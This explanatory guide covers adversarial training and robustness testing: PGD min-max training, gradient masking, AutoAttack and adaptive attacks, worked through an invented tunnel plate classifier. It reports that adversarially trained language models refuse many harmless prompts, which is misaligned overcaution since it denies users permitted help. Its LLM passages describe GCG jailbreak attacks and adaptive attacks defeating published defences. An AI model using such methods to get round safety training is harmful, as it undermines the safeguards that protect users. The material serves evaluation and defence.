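# Testing and documenting the effects of adversarial training on deployed machine-learning systems

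## What does adversarial training do, and why test the model again afterwards?

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers attack the model during training and train it on the inputs used in the attacks, each paired with the output the model should have given. The method began with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers have since adapted it to large language models, where the attack is a piece of text and the unwanted output may be instructions for a crime.

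Adversarial training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. The model uses the same weights for every input, tampered with or not, so what the developer knew about the old model may no longer hold for either kind. Because of how the training works, the figures reported during it are a poor substitute for a fresh test.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

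An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a different label. They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and a person could hardly see the difference. Random noise that made handwritten digits barely readable still left about half the answers right, while much fainter calculated changes left none right. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker does not always need a copy of the target model.

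Part of the explanation is arithmetic. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of the *n* input values shifts by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Even when ε is too small to see, the sum can grow a lot because *n* is large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values.

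Asking whether a model resists attack is meaningful only with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats a threat model as a requirement for scientific work, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, where the attacker wants any wrong class, from targeted ones, where the attacker wants a particular class. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker has the model itself, to "black-box", where the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Researchers usually set a numerical limit on the change an attacker can make. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, list the common measures: the number of values changed (L0), the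 ordinary geometric length of the whole change (L2), and the largest change to any single value (L∞).

In an invented example, a camera at the entrance to a road tunnel photographs the plates on lorries that carry hazardous goods, and a classifier reads each plate and assigns the cargo to a class. The tunnel's control system then admits, holds or diverts the lorry, so the classifier is a safety component of road traffic management. The developers have held out 1,000 labelled images as a test set. In their threat model, the attacker aims to make the classifier output any wrong class, has a full copy of the weights, and can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

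That last assumption is convenient for the mathematics but less realistic for the tunnel, where a smuggler can hardly edit the camera's pixels but can easily put tape on a plate. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, describe a similar case in which a self-driving car misreads a stop sign with an adversarial sticker on it.

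### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the model's error becomes small. An attack turns this round, as lecture notes from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, explain: the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input so that the error becomes large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put one search inside the other, which has been the standard statement of adversarial training ever since. The inner search is the attacker's, and it gives *W*, the worst loss that a permitted alteration can cause on one image:

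$$W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The outer search is the developer's, and it looks for the weights that make the average of *W* as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ W(\theta,x,y)$$

The other symbols have these meanings.

- *x* is an image and *y* its correct class.
- δ is the alteration, one number for each pixel value, which the attacker adds to the image.
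- 𝒮 is the set of alterations that the threat model permits. For the tunnel it holds every δ whose entries all lie between −8 and 8.
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct class.
- The maximum over δ is the attacker's part: the permitted alteration that does the most harm to this image.
- 𝔼 is the average over images and labels from 𝒟, the distribution of cases the model will meet. Developers approximate it with their training images.
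- θ stands for the weights, and the minimum over θ is the developer's part: the weights for which the average worst case is least bad.

If training reduced the formula's average worst-case loss almost to zero, practically no permitted alteration would fool the model. But developers cannot normally compute the inner maximum for a large network, because the loss rises and falls irregularly as the pixels change, and a search that finds one high point may miss a higher one elsewhere. In practice, adversarial training minimises the loss at the alterations that one particular search finds.

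Training on examples found by a good search still works much better than training on random variations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on examples found by a single-step search, and its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same size instead, the error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

### One training step

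Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with several. Their search is projected gradient descent (PGD), and it repeats this update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after *t* steps, α is the step size, and ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient, which gives how much a slight increase in each pixel value would change the loss. The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range.

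Suppose the tunnel developers copy the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The limit is 8 levels, and the program takes seven steps of 2 levels each. It draws a batch of plate images and starts each one at a random point within the limit, so a pixel value of 120 might start at 123. The program computes the gradient and finds that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, so it raises the value to 125. It computes the gradient again on the altered image and raises the value to 127. The next step would take it to 129, but the permitted range is 112 to 128, so the projection sets it at 128. At each step, the program also adjusts all the other pixels, each in the direction that the gradient indicates would raise the loss.

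After seven steps, the program has an attacked image. As in ordinary training, it then pairs the image with the correct class, measures the loss and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because the weights have changed, the program has to start the attack from scratch for the next batch. Each update therefore takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

Danskin's theorem justifies training on the inputs an attack finds. If the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, a weight change that lowers the loss at that point also lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, so they relied on experiments. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the searches ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack based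 on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that their searches might have missed isolated points with higher loss.

### When the attack is a text

Someone attacking the tunnel classifier must keep the plate recognisable as the same plate, or the original label would no longer be correct, whereas someone attacking a chatbot may write anything. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of attacks on language models, infer from this difference that training against small alterations smooths a model's response to its input, while training against free text restricts what the model can output. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, keep the min-max form for language models, but their defence aims for a harmless output to any prompt instead of a constant label.

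The training method in HarmBench alternates between attacking the model and updating its weights. It keeps a pool of 180 prompts, each paired with a text that an attacker would like the model to produce. In every round, it picks eight prompts and improves them with five steps of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to rewrite a prompt so that the model becomes more likely to produce the target text. It then updates the weights to make the target text less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The prompts stay in the pool between rounds because GCG needed about 20 minutes to build a single one from scratch. Another approach needs less computation and makes small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts words. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares defences that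 include this approach and a variant that disturbs the model's internal activations.

For language models the usual measure is the attack success rate, which Mazeika and colleagues define for one unwanted behaviour *y* as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\left(f(x_i),\,y\right)$$

The attacker submits *N* prompts, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to prompt *i*, and the judge *c* returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The judge, which is often also a model, makes mistakes. HarmBench's judge agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 70% for an older method designed mainly to detect refusals.

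Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, add that the attack success rate depends on which harmful requests the testers choose, what the attacker may do, and how the testers combine repeated attempts. The last of these alone can change the rate greatly. If an attack works one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, an attacker with twenty attempts succeeds about 64% of the time, so testers could correctly report either 5% or 64% for the same model.

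### Measuring the tunnel classifier

The two basic measures for a classifier are clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. The developers in the invented example measure both before and after adversarial training, running the seven-step PGD attack afresh each time on the model being tested.

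| 1,000 test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97% (970 images) | 93% (930 images) |
| Robust accuracy under the training attack | 2% (20 images) | 61% (610 images) |
| Attack success rate, all images | 98% | 39% |
| Attack success rate, only images the model got right unaltered | 97.9% (950 of 970) | 34.4% (320 of 930) |

The last row assumes that if the model got an image right under attack, it also got it right without the attack. The two success rates differ because the trained model misclassifies 70 images even without an attack, and the third row counts those as successes for the attacker. Either convention is defensible, as long as the developers state which one they use.

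Residual robustness is the robustness the finished model showed under stated attacks, together with the attacks that still succeed. An entry therefore needs both the 61% figure and a description of the failures that states which plates the model misclassified under attack, which wrong classes it assigned them, and how large the changes to the plates were.

Residual risk is different from residual robustness. Gipiškis and colleagues follow the European Union's AI Act in defining risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures, judged for the whole system. For example, the same classifier could be used at two tunnels, one where an attendant checks every lorry's cargo papers before the barrier opens and another where the barrier opens on the classifier's output alone. The residual robustness would be the same at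 both tunnels, but the residual risk would differ. The 39% is also not the chance of an accident, because it doesn't account for how often people tamper with plates or what happens after a misreading.

### Why the training figures are not enough

A model should be tested again with attacks other than the one used in training, because any single attack may miss the most harmful alteration. Robust accuracy under one attack is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure for the threat model. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 network kept 50.0% accuracy under the seven-step attack used in training, but 45.8% when the same attack ran for 20 steps. A different kind of attack can reveal a much larger gap. Hu and colleagues applied embedding-based adversarial training to Llama3-8B, a small open-weight language model, and the success rate of GCG fell from 39% to 4%. They also tested an attack in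 which a second language model starts from a harmful answer and fills in a prompt that could have led to it. The success rate of that attack fell only from 98% to 88%.

Training also optimised the model against this attack, so testing with the same attack is biased in the model's favour. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on a one-step attack with a large permitted change, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of alterations that the attack produces and had no robustness to PGD. A developer who looked only at the one-step score would have thought the training had succeeded. The effect was milder in HarmBench, where adversarial training with GCG helped less against attacks that work differently from GCG. Progress on the training images can also be misleading, because robustness on unseen data can decline as training continues, a problem that Gipiškis and colleagues list as "robust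 overfitting".

Old attack images are no better as a test. Mądry and colleagues used a seven-step method to compute images that fooled an ordinarily trained copy of their CIFAR10 network, and the adversarially trained network classified 86.0% of them correctly. It classified 50.0% correctly when they used the same method to compute images from its own weights.

Finally, adversarial training may have changed other properties of the model. The tunnel classifier lost four points of clean accuracy, which a developer will notice by measuring it, but other changes are easier to miss. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed (0.638 before, 0.637 after), but its rate of compliance with harmless requests that sound risky dropped from 0.660 to 0.464. *CHASE* (2026) reports an adversarially trained language model that refuses more than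 70% of certain harmless prompts, including prompts with figurative language and safe requests framed as games or stories. Jailbreaks, the prompts people write to get around a model's refusals, often use the same framings.

### What follows from the 61%

After adversarial training, the number of test images that survived the same attack procedure rose from 20 to 610. This is good evidence that the training had an effect, but training can also leave a model with gradients that no longer guide the search, so the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist. Goodfellow and colleagues' figures include a small example of a search missing adversarial examples. Attacked digits computed on their original model fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while digits computed on the trained model itself fooled it only 17.9% of the time. An attacker who knows the model should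 do at least as well as one who does not, so the one-step search must have missed adversarial examples for some digits.

The model misreads 390 of the tunnel images under the attack, and no later test can change that result. For the other 610, the attack searched for a harmful alteration, taking seven steps from a random start, and did not find one, but one may still exist. A longer search, or one adapted to this model, may therefore lower the 61% figure but cannot raise it within the same threat model. The figure gives no information about tape, dirt or changes of more than 8 levels, because the developers tested none of them.

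## Which attacks should the trained model be tested against?

The tunnel classifier's 61% can only fall as testers try better attacks. Several models with published defences had reportedly classified more than half of attacked images correctly, but got almost none right when other researchers retested them. Often the original attack had failed for a reason that had little to do with robustness. Testers should therefore run several different kinds of attack and check that each one works.

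### How early defences appeared to work

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the class probabilities that a first network outputs. Early tests suggested that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defense also resisted the single-step search that Goodfellow and colleagues had used.

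Carlini and Wagner slightly modified a standard attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). Against a defensively distilled network, the modified attack pushed 96.4% of handwritten digits into a wrong class chosen by the attacker, and changed only 4.7% of the pixels on average. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) later introduced three new attacks that succeeded 100% of the time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

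The older attacks had failed because distillation makes a network's internal scores very large. A classifier computes a score *z* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities *p*. With the usual loss, called cross-entropy, the gradient that guides an attack on an image of class *y* is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose the tunnel classifier gives three classes the scores 12, 10 and 4, and the first class is correct. That class has a probability of 88%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every score by 100 keeps the classes in the same order for every possible image, so exactly the same adversarial examples exist. But the second class's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision. Every term of the gradient is then zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point and the tester records the image as robust.

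Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradient-based attacks fail while adversarial examples still exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports an extreme case in a published CIFAR10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the same PGD attack give a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

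In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had claimed that their defences resisted an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and one partially, within the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen.

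One of the broken defences randomly resized each image and added a random border before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of random patterns and left the model with 32.8% accuracy. They had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random draws at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

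Adversarial training with PGD withstood the attacks far better. Mądry and colleagues' model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR10, while the six defences that broke completely kept between 0% and 9% when used without adversarial training. The ninth defence, also a form of adversarial training, kept only 15% even though the permitted change was about half as large, but its designers had reported a similarly low figure.

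However, adding adversarial training to a defence that masks gradients does not solve the problem. Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, had a reported robust accuracy of 80% when combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. The attack used in training had been too weak against this unusual input format, so the model had not learned to resist a stronger one. The original results already gave reason to doubt the 80% figure, because attack images computed on a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access should have done at least as well.

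The pattern continued for years, and adversarial training has remained the main exception. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust in practice, but lists serious limits: it is hard to apply to large models, lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and does not protect against other threat models.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients. Each follows from the fact that a stronger attacker should never do worse than a weaker one. The checks below combine their list with advice from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist of common errors in robustness tests.

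| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack breaks more images than a many-step attack | Run both with the same limit on the change. The many-step attack should win. |
| An attack without gradients beats one with gradients | Compare the two image by image. Only a few images should fall to the first and survive the second. |
| An attack with no limit on the change leaves some images correctly classified | Raise the limit until accuracy reaches zero. At 128 levels the attacker can turn any image plain grey, so accuracy above guessing means that the attack is faulty. |
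| Random alterations fool the model where the gradient attack failed | Take about a hundred images and try at least 100,000 random alterations of each, all within the limit. |
| A larger limit does not raise the success rate | Plot robust accuracy at several limits, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels. The curve should keep falling until it reaches zero. |

These checks use large limits to test whether the attack works, not whether the classifier resists changes of more than 8 levels. If a check shows a sign that the attack is faulty, the testers should repair the attack and rerun it before they record a figure.

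A model that shows none of the five signs may still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) noted in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the signs as a sufficient test. They argued that the signs miss some cases, which is a particular concern for defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list of signs might be incomplete.

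### A longer run of the training attack

The easiest first test is to rerun the training attack with more steps and more starting points. The checklist recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack fools the model on more images, and it reports that at least ten random starting points work well. On CIFAR10 with a limit of 8 levels, gradient attacks generally converge within 1,000 steps. Testers cannot justify a shorter run by assuming that the attacker has little computing power, because almost anyone who can run 100 steps can run 1,000.

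This test can show that the seven-step search stopped too early, but it cannot detect a masked gradient, because a search with no useful direction to follow makes no progress even in a thousand steps. A loss that levels off also does not prove that the search has found the worst alteration. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off after a few steps at a lower loss than a better search reaches.

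### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers could run a strong set of attacks without tuning any settings. Each of its four attacks can expose a different weakness in the earlier test.

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps twice as large as the permitted change and halves them when progress slows, each time returning to the best point so far. It can break images on which fixed steps overshoot or stall.
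- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. It can succeed where very large scores have wiped out the ordinary gradient.
- FAB searches for the smallest alteration that changes the class. It can break images that the other searches miss, and it works on some models with masked gradients.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

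The loss in APGD-DLR, the difference of logits ratio, compares the model's scores with one another:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\,\frac{\text{score of the correct class}-\text{best score among the wrong classes}}{\text{highest score}-\text{third-highest score}}$$

For the tunnel scores of 12, 10 and 4, the loss is −(12 − 10)/(12 − 4), or −0.25. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/800, which is still −0.25. The scaling that stopped PGD therefore has no effect on this loss. AutoAttack's targeted version of the loss uses a slightly different denominator but is also unaffected by scaling.

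Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 models from published defences that involve no randomness. For all but one model, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. For the exception, the suite's result differed by 0.03 points from the reported figure, which the model's designers had needed 180 restarts of a 200-step attack to get. Robust accuracy for the model of Mądry and colleagues fell by only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

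The four attacks in AutoAttack can give very different results on the same model. On one model, APGD-CE left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while APGD-DLR left none. APGD-DLR was the most reliable of the four, but on its worst model it left accuracy almost 12 percentage points higher than the best attack did. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

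### Query-only and transfer attacks

Square Attack is already a query-only, or black-box, attack, but the checklist recommends trying at least one gradient-free attack and one that sees only the final class label. Such attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image. They are mainly useful for diagnosis, because a query-only attack that beats the gradient attacks is strong evidence of gradient masking.

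Croce and Hein tested the defence *k*-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the output jump. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy for one such model. Croce and Hein measured between 32% and 79% under AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks, but only 20.4% under Square Attack, which relies on queries alone. Query-only attacks, however, tend to do badly against models whose outputs vary at random.

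In a transfer attack, testers compute adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the target. This doesn't require the target's gradients, so masking them offers little protection. The substitute should be as similar to the target as possible. For the tunnel, following the checklist would mean using the classifier from before adversarial training and a second adversarially trained network as substitutes, and also trying attack images that fool several such models at once.

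However, a failed transfer attack is only weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if their training started from different random weights.

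### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that testers design with knowledge of the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already gone through some adaptive testing. They reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below the published claim. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

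They read each defence's paper and code, guessed why existing attacks might fail, and chose a loss that increases only when the attack gets closer to success. Then they ran the attack, studied what went wrong and tried again. Against *k*-winners-take-all, they saw that the gradient was valid only in a tiny region around each image, so they averaged it over many nearby points. This reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack with this defence from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left a network with the same defence at 18.5%, which would have looked like modest but real robustness.

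In another case, the designers tested their defence with an attack that had the wrong goal. The defence had an adversarially trained detector for each class, and it rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave a low score. The designers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although an attacker has to fool only one. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, robust accuracy dropped from 30% to 11%. They stopped there because the defence was simple, and because doubling the steps to 200 and using ten starting points lowered it by only about one more percentage point. These are sensible reasons to stop searching, but they do not prove that no better attack exists.

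*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks also defeated most of the published language-model defences it re-tested, including some whose original evaluations reported very few successful attacks.

### Is a standard suite ever enough?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. But Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, that a standard suite of attacks is mostly accurate for models that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when classifying and do not run an optimisation loop on each input. RobustBench accepts only models that meet these conditions. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks by outside researchers and ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

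On 2 April 2026, the leading CIFAR10 model on RobustBench had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8 levels. The best CIFAR10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests had 59.53% robust accuracy under the same limit. That is a large improvement, but the leading model still misclassifies more than a quarter of these small photographs under attack.

The second-placed model shows that an adaptive attack can find weaknesses AutoAttack misses. Its developers had added an extra operation to an adversarially trained network, and it scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first. An attack adapted to the extra operation lowered the score to 73.10%. In another RobustBench ranking, an adapted attack lowered the score of a model with the same operation from 44.78% to 42.25%, which moved it out of first place.

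The models ranked first have no such addition, and their best known figures are within 0.01 points of AutoAttack's, though perhaps nobody has tried as hard to break them. These cases still suggest a working rule that a standard suite gets close to the best known result for a plain adversarially trained classifier, but each added component needs an attack aimed at it.

### The choice of attack software

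Two programs with the same attack name can give very different results. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both classifications and gradient computations. For each image, the researchers recorded the smallest change with which any attack had fooled the model. They then scored every implementation by how close it came to those best results:

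$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}$$

Here ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the limit at which the combined attacks break every image. *A*ₐ is the area under attack *a*'s curve of robust accuracy against the limit, and *A*\* is the same area for all attacks combined. Suppose the tunnel classifier has 93% clean accuracy and the combined attacks break every image at 20 levels, so that ρε₀ is 18.6. If the combined area is 8.6 and one attack's area is 9.6, that attack scores (18.6 − 9.6)/(18.6 − 8.6), or 90%. The researchers averaged these scores over the classifiers.

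No implementation reached 100%, which supports running several attacks together. Versions of the same attack also scored very differently. On CIFAR10, with a limit on the total change to all pixel values, the original code for APGD scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the fixed budget before the attack had tried smaller changes. Extra restarts are still useful when testers have the computing resources to run them. With a limit on the largest single change, as in the tunnel example, the gap was smaller, and the two versions scored 97.5% and 77.5%.

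On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the original code did worse than the version in another library, AdvLib, scoring 39.1% against 97% under the same kind of limit. Cinà and colleagues noted that the original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used DLR loss. They also found coding errors that made some attacks crash.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that if an assessor certifies a model using a weak implementation of an attack, a better attack may still fool the model easily. A simple precaution is to test the implementation on a model known to be vulnerable. The tunnel classifier got 2% of attacked images right before adversarial training, so if that untrained version still gets 30% right, the implementation is faulty or badly configured.

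### The tunnel classifier under the full suite

The tunnel developers hand the trained classifier to testers, who run all the attacks with the original limit of 8 levels. The testers base the adaptive attack on the details of the defence. The classifier has 13 classes, and AutoAttack's targeted searches cover only the nine most likely wrong ones. The testers therefore write a longer search that targets all 12 wrong classes and starts from the most promising alterations found so far.

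| Attack | Images still correct under this attack alone | Images still correct under every attack so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training attack, 7 steps, 1 start | 610 | 610 |
| Training attack, 200 steps, 10 starts | 565 | 565 |
| AutoAttack | 505 | 502 |
| Longer query-only attack | 588 | 500 |
| Transfer attack | 790 | 500 |
| Adaptive attack | 496 | 490 |

Robust accuracy is now 49%, down from 61%. The last column follows the checklist's advice to combine attacks image by image:

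$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} r_a(x_i)$$

$r_a(x_i)$ is 1 if the model classifies image *i* correctly under attack *a*, and 0 otherwise. An image counts as broken if any attack in the set 𝒜 succeeds, because a real attacker can also try several methods. The best single attack would have given 49.6%. The attack success rate is 51% of all images, or 47.3% of the 930 that the model classified correctly without an attack.

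The results show no clear sign of masking. The query-only and transfer attacks each broke fewer images than the longer gradient attack, as expected. However, the query-only attack broke two images that every earlier attack had missed, so the testers examine why the gradient attacks failed on them. They also raise the limit step by step, and accuracy falls steadily to zero.

The model, the images and the permitted change all stayed the same, so the 12-point drop came entirely from better searching. Anyone comparing the 49% with another classifier's figure therefore needs to know which attacks produced each number. For every attack, the testers record the software version, loss, number of steps and number of starts. They also record which attack succeeded on each image.

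## Does the robustness extend to attacks and conditions left out of training?

The tunnel classifier's 49% robust accuracy applies only to attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. In use, the classifier also has to handle fog, lorries with tape or mud on them, and a camera that may be slightly askew. Adversarial training usually gives some protection against changes it did not include, but often much less than the robust accuracy suggests, and sometimes almost none.

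### Why one limit does not cover another

In a plate image with 150,000 values, changing every value by 8 levels, the limit used in training, produces a total change of 1.2 million levels. A sticker that covers 2% of the image and changes each of the 3,000 values under it by 150 levels produces a total change of 450,000. The sticker changes the image less in total, but it changes each value it covers by almost 19 times the training limit, so adversarial training included nothing like it.

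A model may also resist one kind of change by relying on evidence that another kind can easily destroy. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. The classifier has to guess a label *y*, either +1 or −1, from one strong feature and *d* weak ones:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1)$$

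Each weak feature is a random number with an average of η in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, one feature alone is almost useless. But their sum averages 200 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time. Two attackers try to fool the classifier.

- The first may shift every feature by 0.04. This moves the sum by 400, so its sign is now right only about 2% of the time. The strong feature barely changes.
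- The second may make a total change of 2 across all features (an L1 limit). Spending it all on the strong feature turns +1 into −1. The same change moves the sum by only 2.

A classifier that uses the strong feature resists the first attacker and fails against the second, and one that uses the sum does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, and always guessing the same class already achieves 50%. They proved nearly the same limit for small changes to every value combined with small rotations and shifts, where a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. Real images are much more complicated than this task, so the proof doesn't show that a plate classifier must have the same trade-off.

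### Training against several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh also looked for the trade-off in CIFAR10 networks, using 1,000 test images. They counted an image as correct only if the network withstood every kind of attack in the row.

| Attacks allowed | Trained on small changes to every value | Trained on both kinds in the row |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 levels per value | 71.0% | – |
| The same, or a total change of up to 2,000 levels | 16.4% | 61.1% |
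| The same as the first row, or rotations of up to 30° with shifts of up to 3 pixels | 8.7% | 65.7% |

The last column describes two different networks, each trained on whichever attack was strongest for each image. This joint training helped a great deal, but it involved a trade-off. Networks trained on a single kind of change scored 71.0% and 66.2% against their own attacks, so without the trade-off a joint network could have reached 66.2% in the second row instead of 61.1%. The computation needed for joint training also grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

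An attacker can also combine attack types. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes, the jointly trained network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. A tester who tries each type separately would miss this drop.

Their work on handwritten digits also shows the risk of gradient masking. A network trained on small changes to every pixel had learned to ignore values below a threshold. This is a sensible defence against small changes, but an attacker with a different limit can push a few pixels over the threshold. Gradient attacks rarely find these changes, because the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold. Networks trained on three kinds of limit at once also learned to ignore low values, and they classified only about half of the digits correctly once the tests included attacks that don't use gradients. Testers therefore need to repeat the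 checks for masking whenever they switch to a new kind of change, even if the model passed them under the original limit.

### Attacks that the developers did not foresee

Joint training can only include attacks that the developers have thought of. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark for the others. It offers 19 attacks, of which eight form the core test. Each attack takes an image effect and lets the attacker control its settings:

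$$x_{\text{adv}}=A(x,\delta),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$$

In the snow attack, for example, *A* draws snowflakes on the image *x*, and δ sets the intensity of each flake. PGD then searches for the settings that do the most harm. Other attacks overlay wood-grain rings or coloured polygons, warp the image, or make parts of it blocky. The attacker has full access to the model, and the rules forbid developers to train on the test attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues also had human participants check that the altered images still showed the same objects.

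The benchmark's score is the average accuracy over the eight core attacks. These are the results for ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under changes of up to 4 levels | Average under the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial, limit on each value (L∞) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial, limit on overall length (L2) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |

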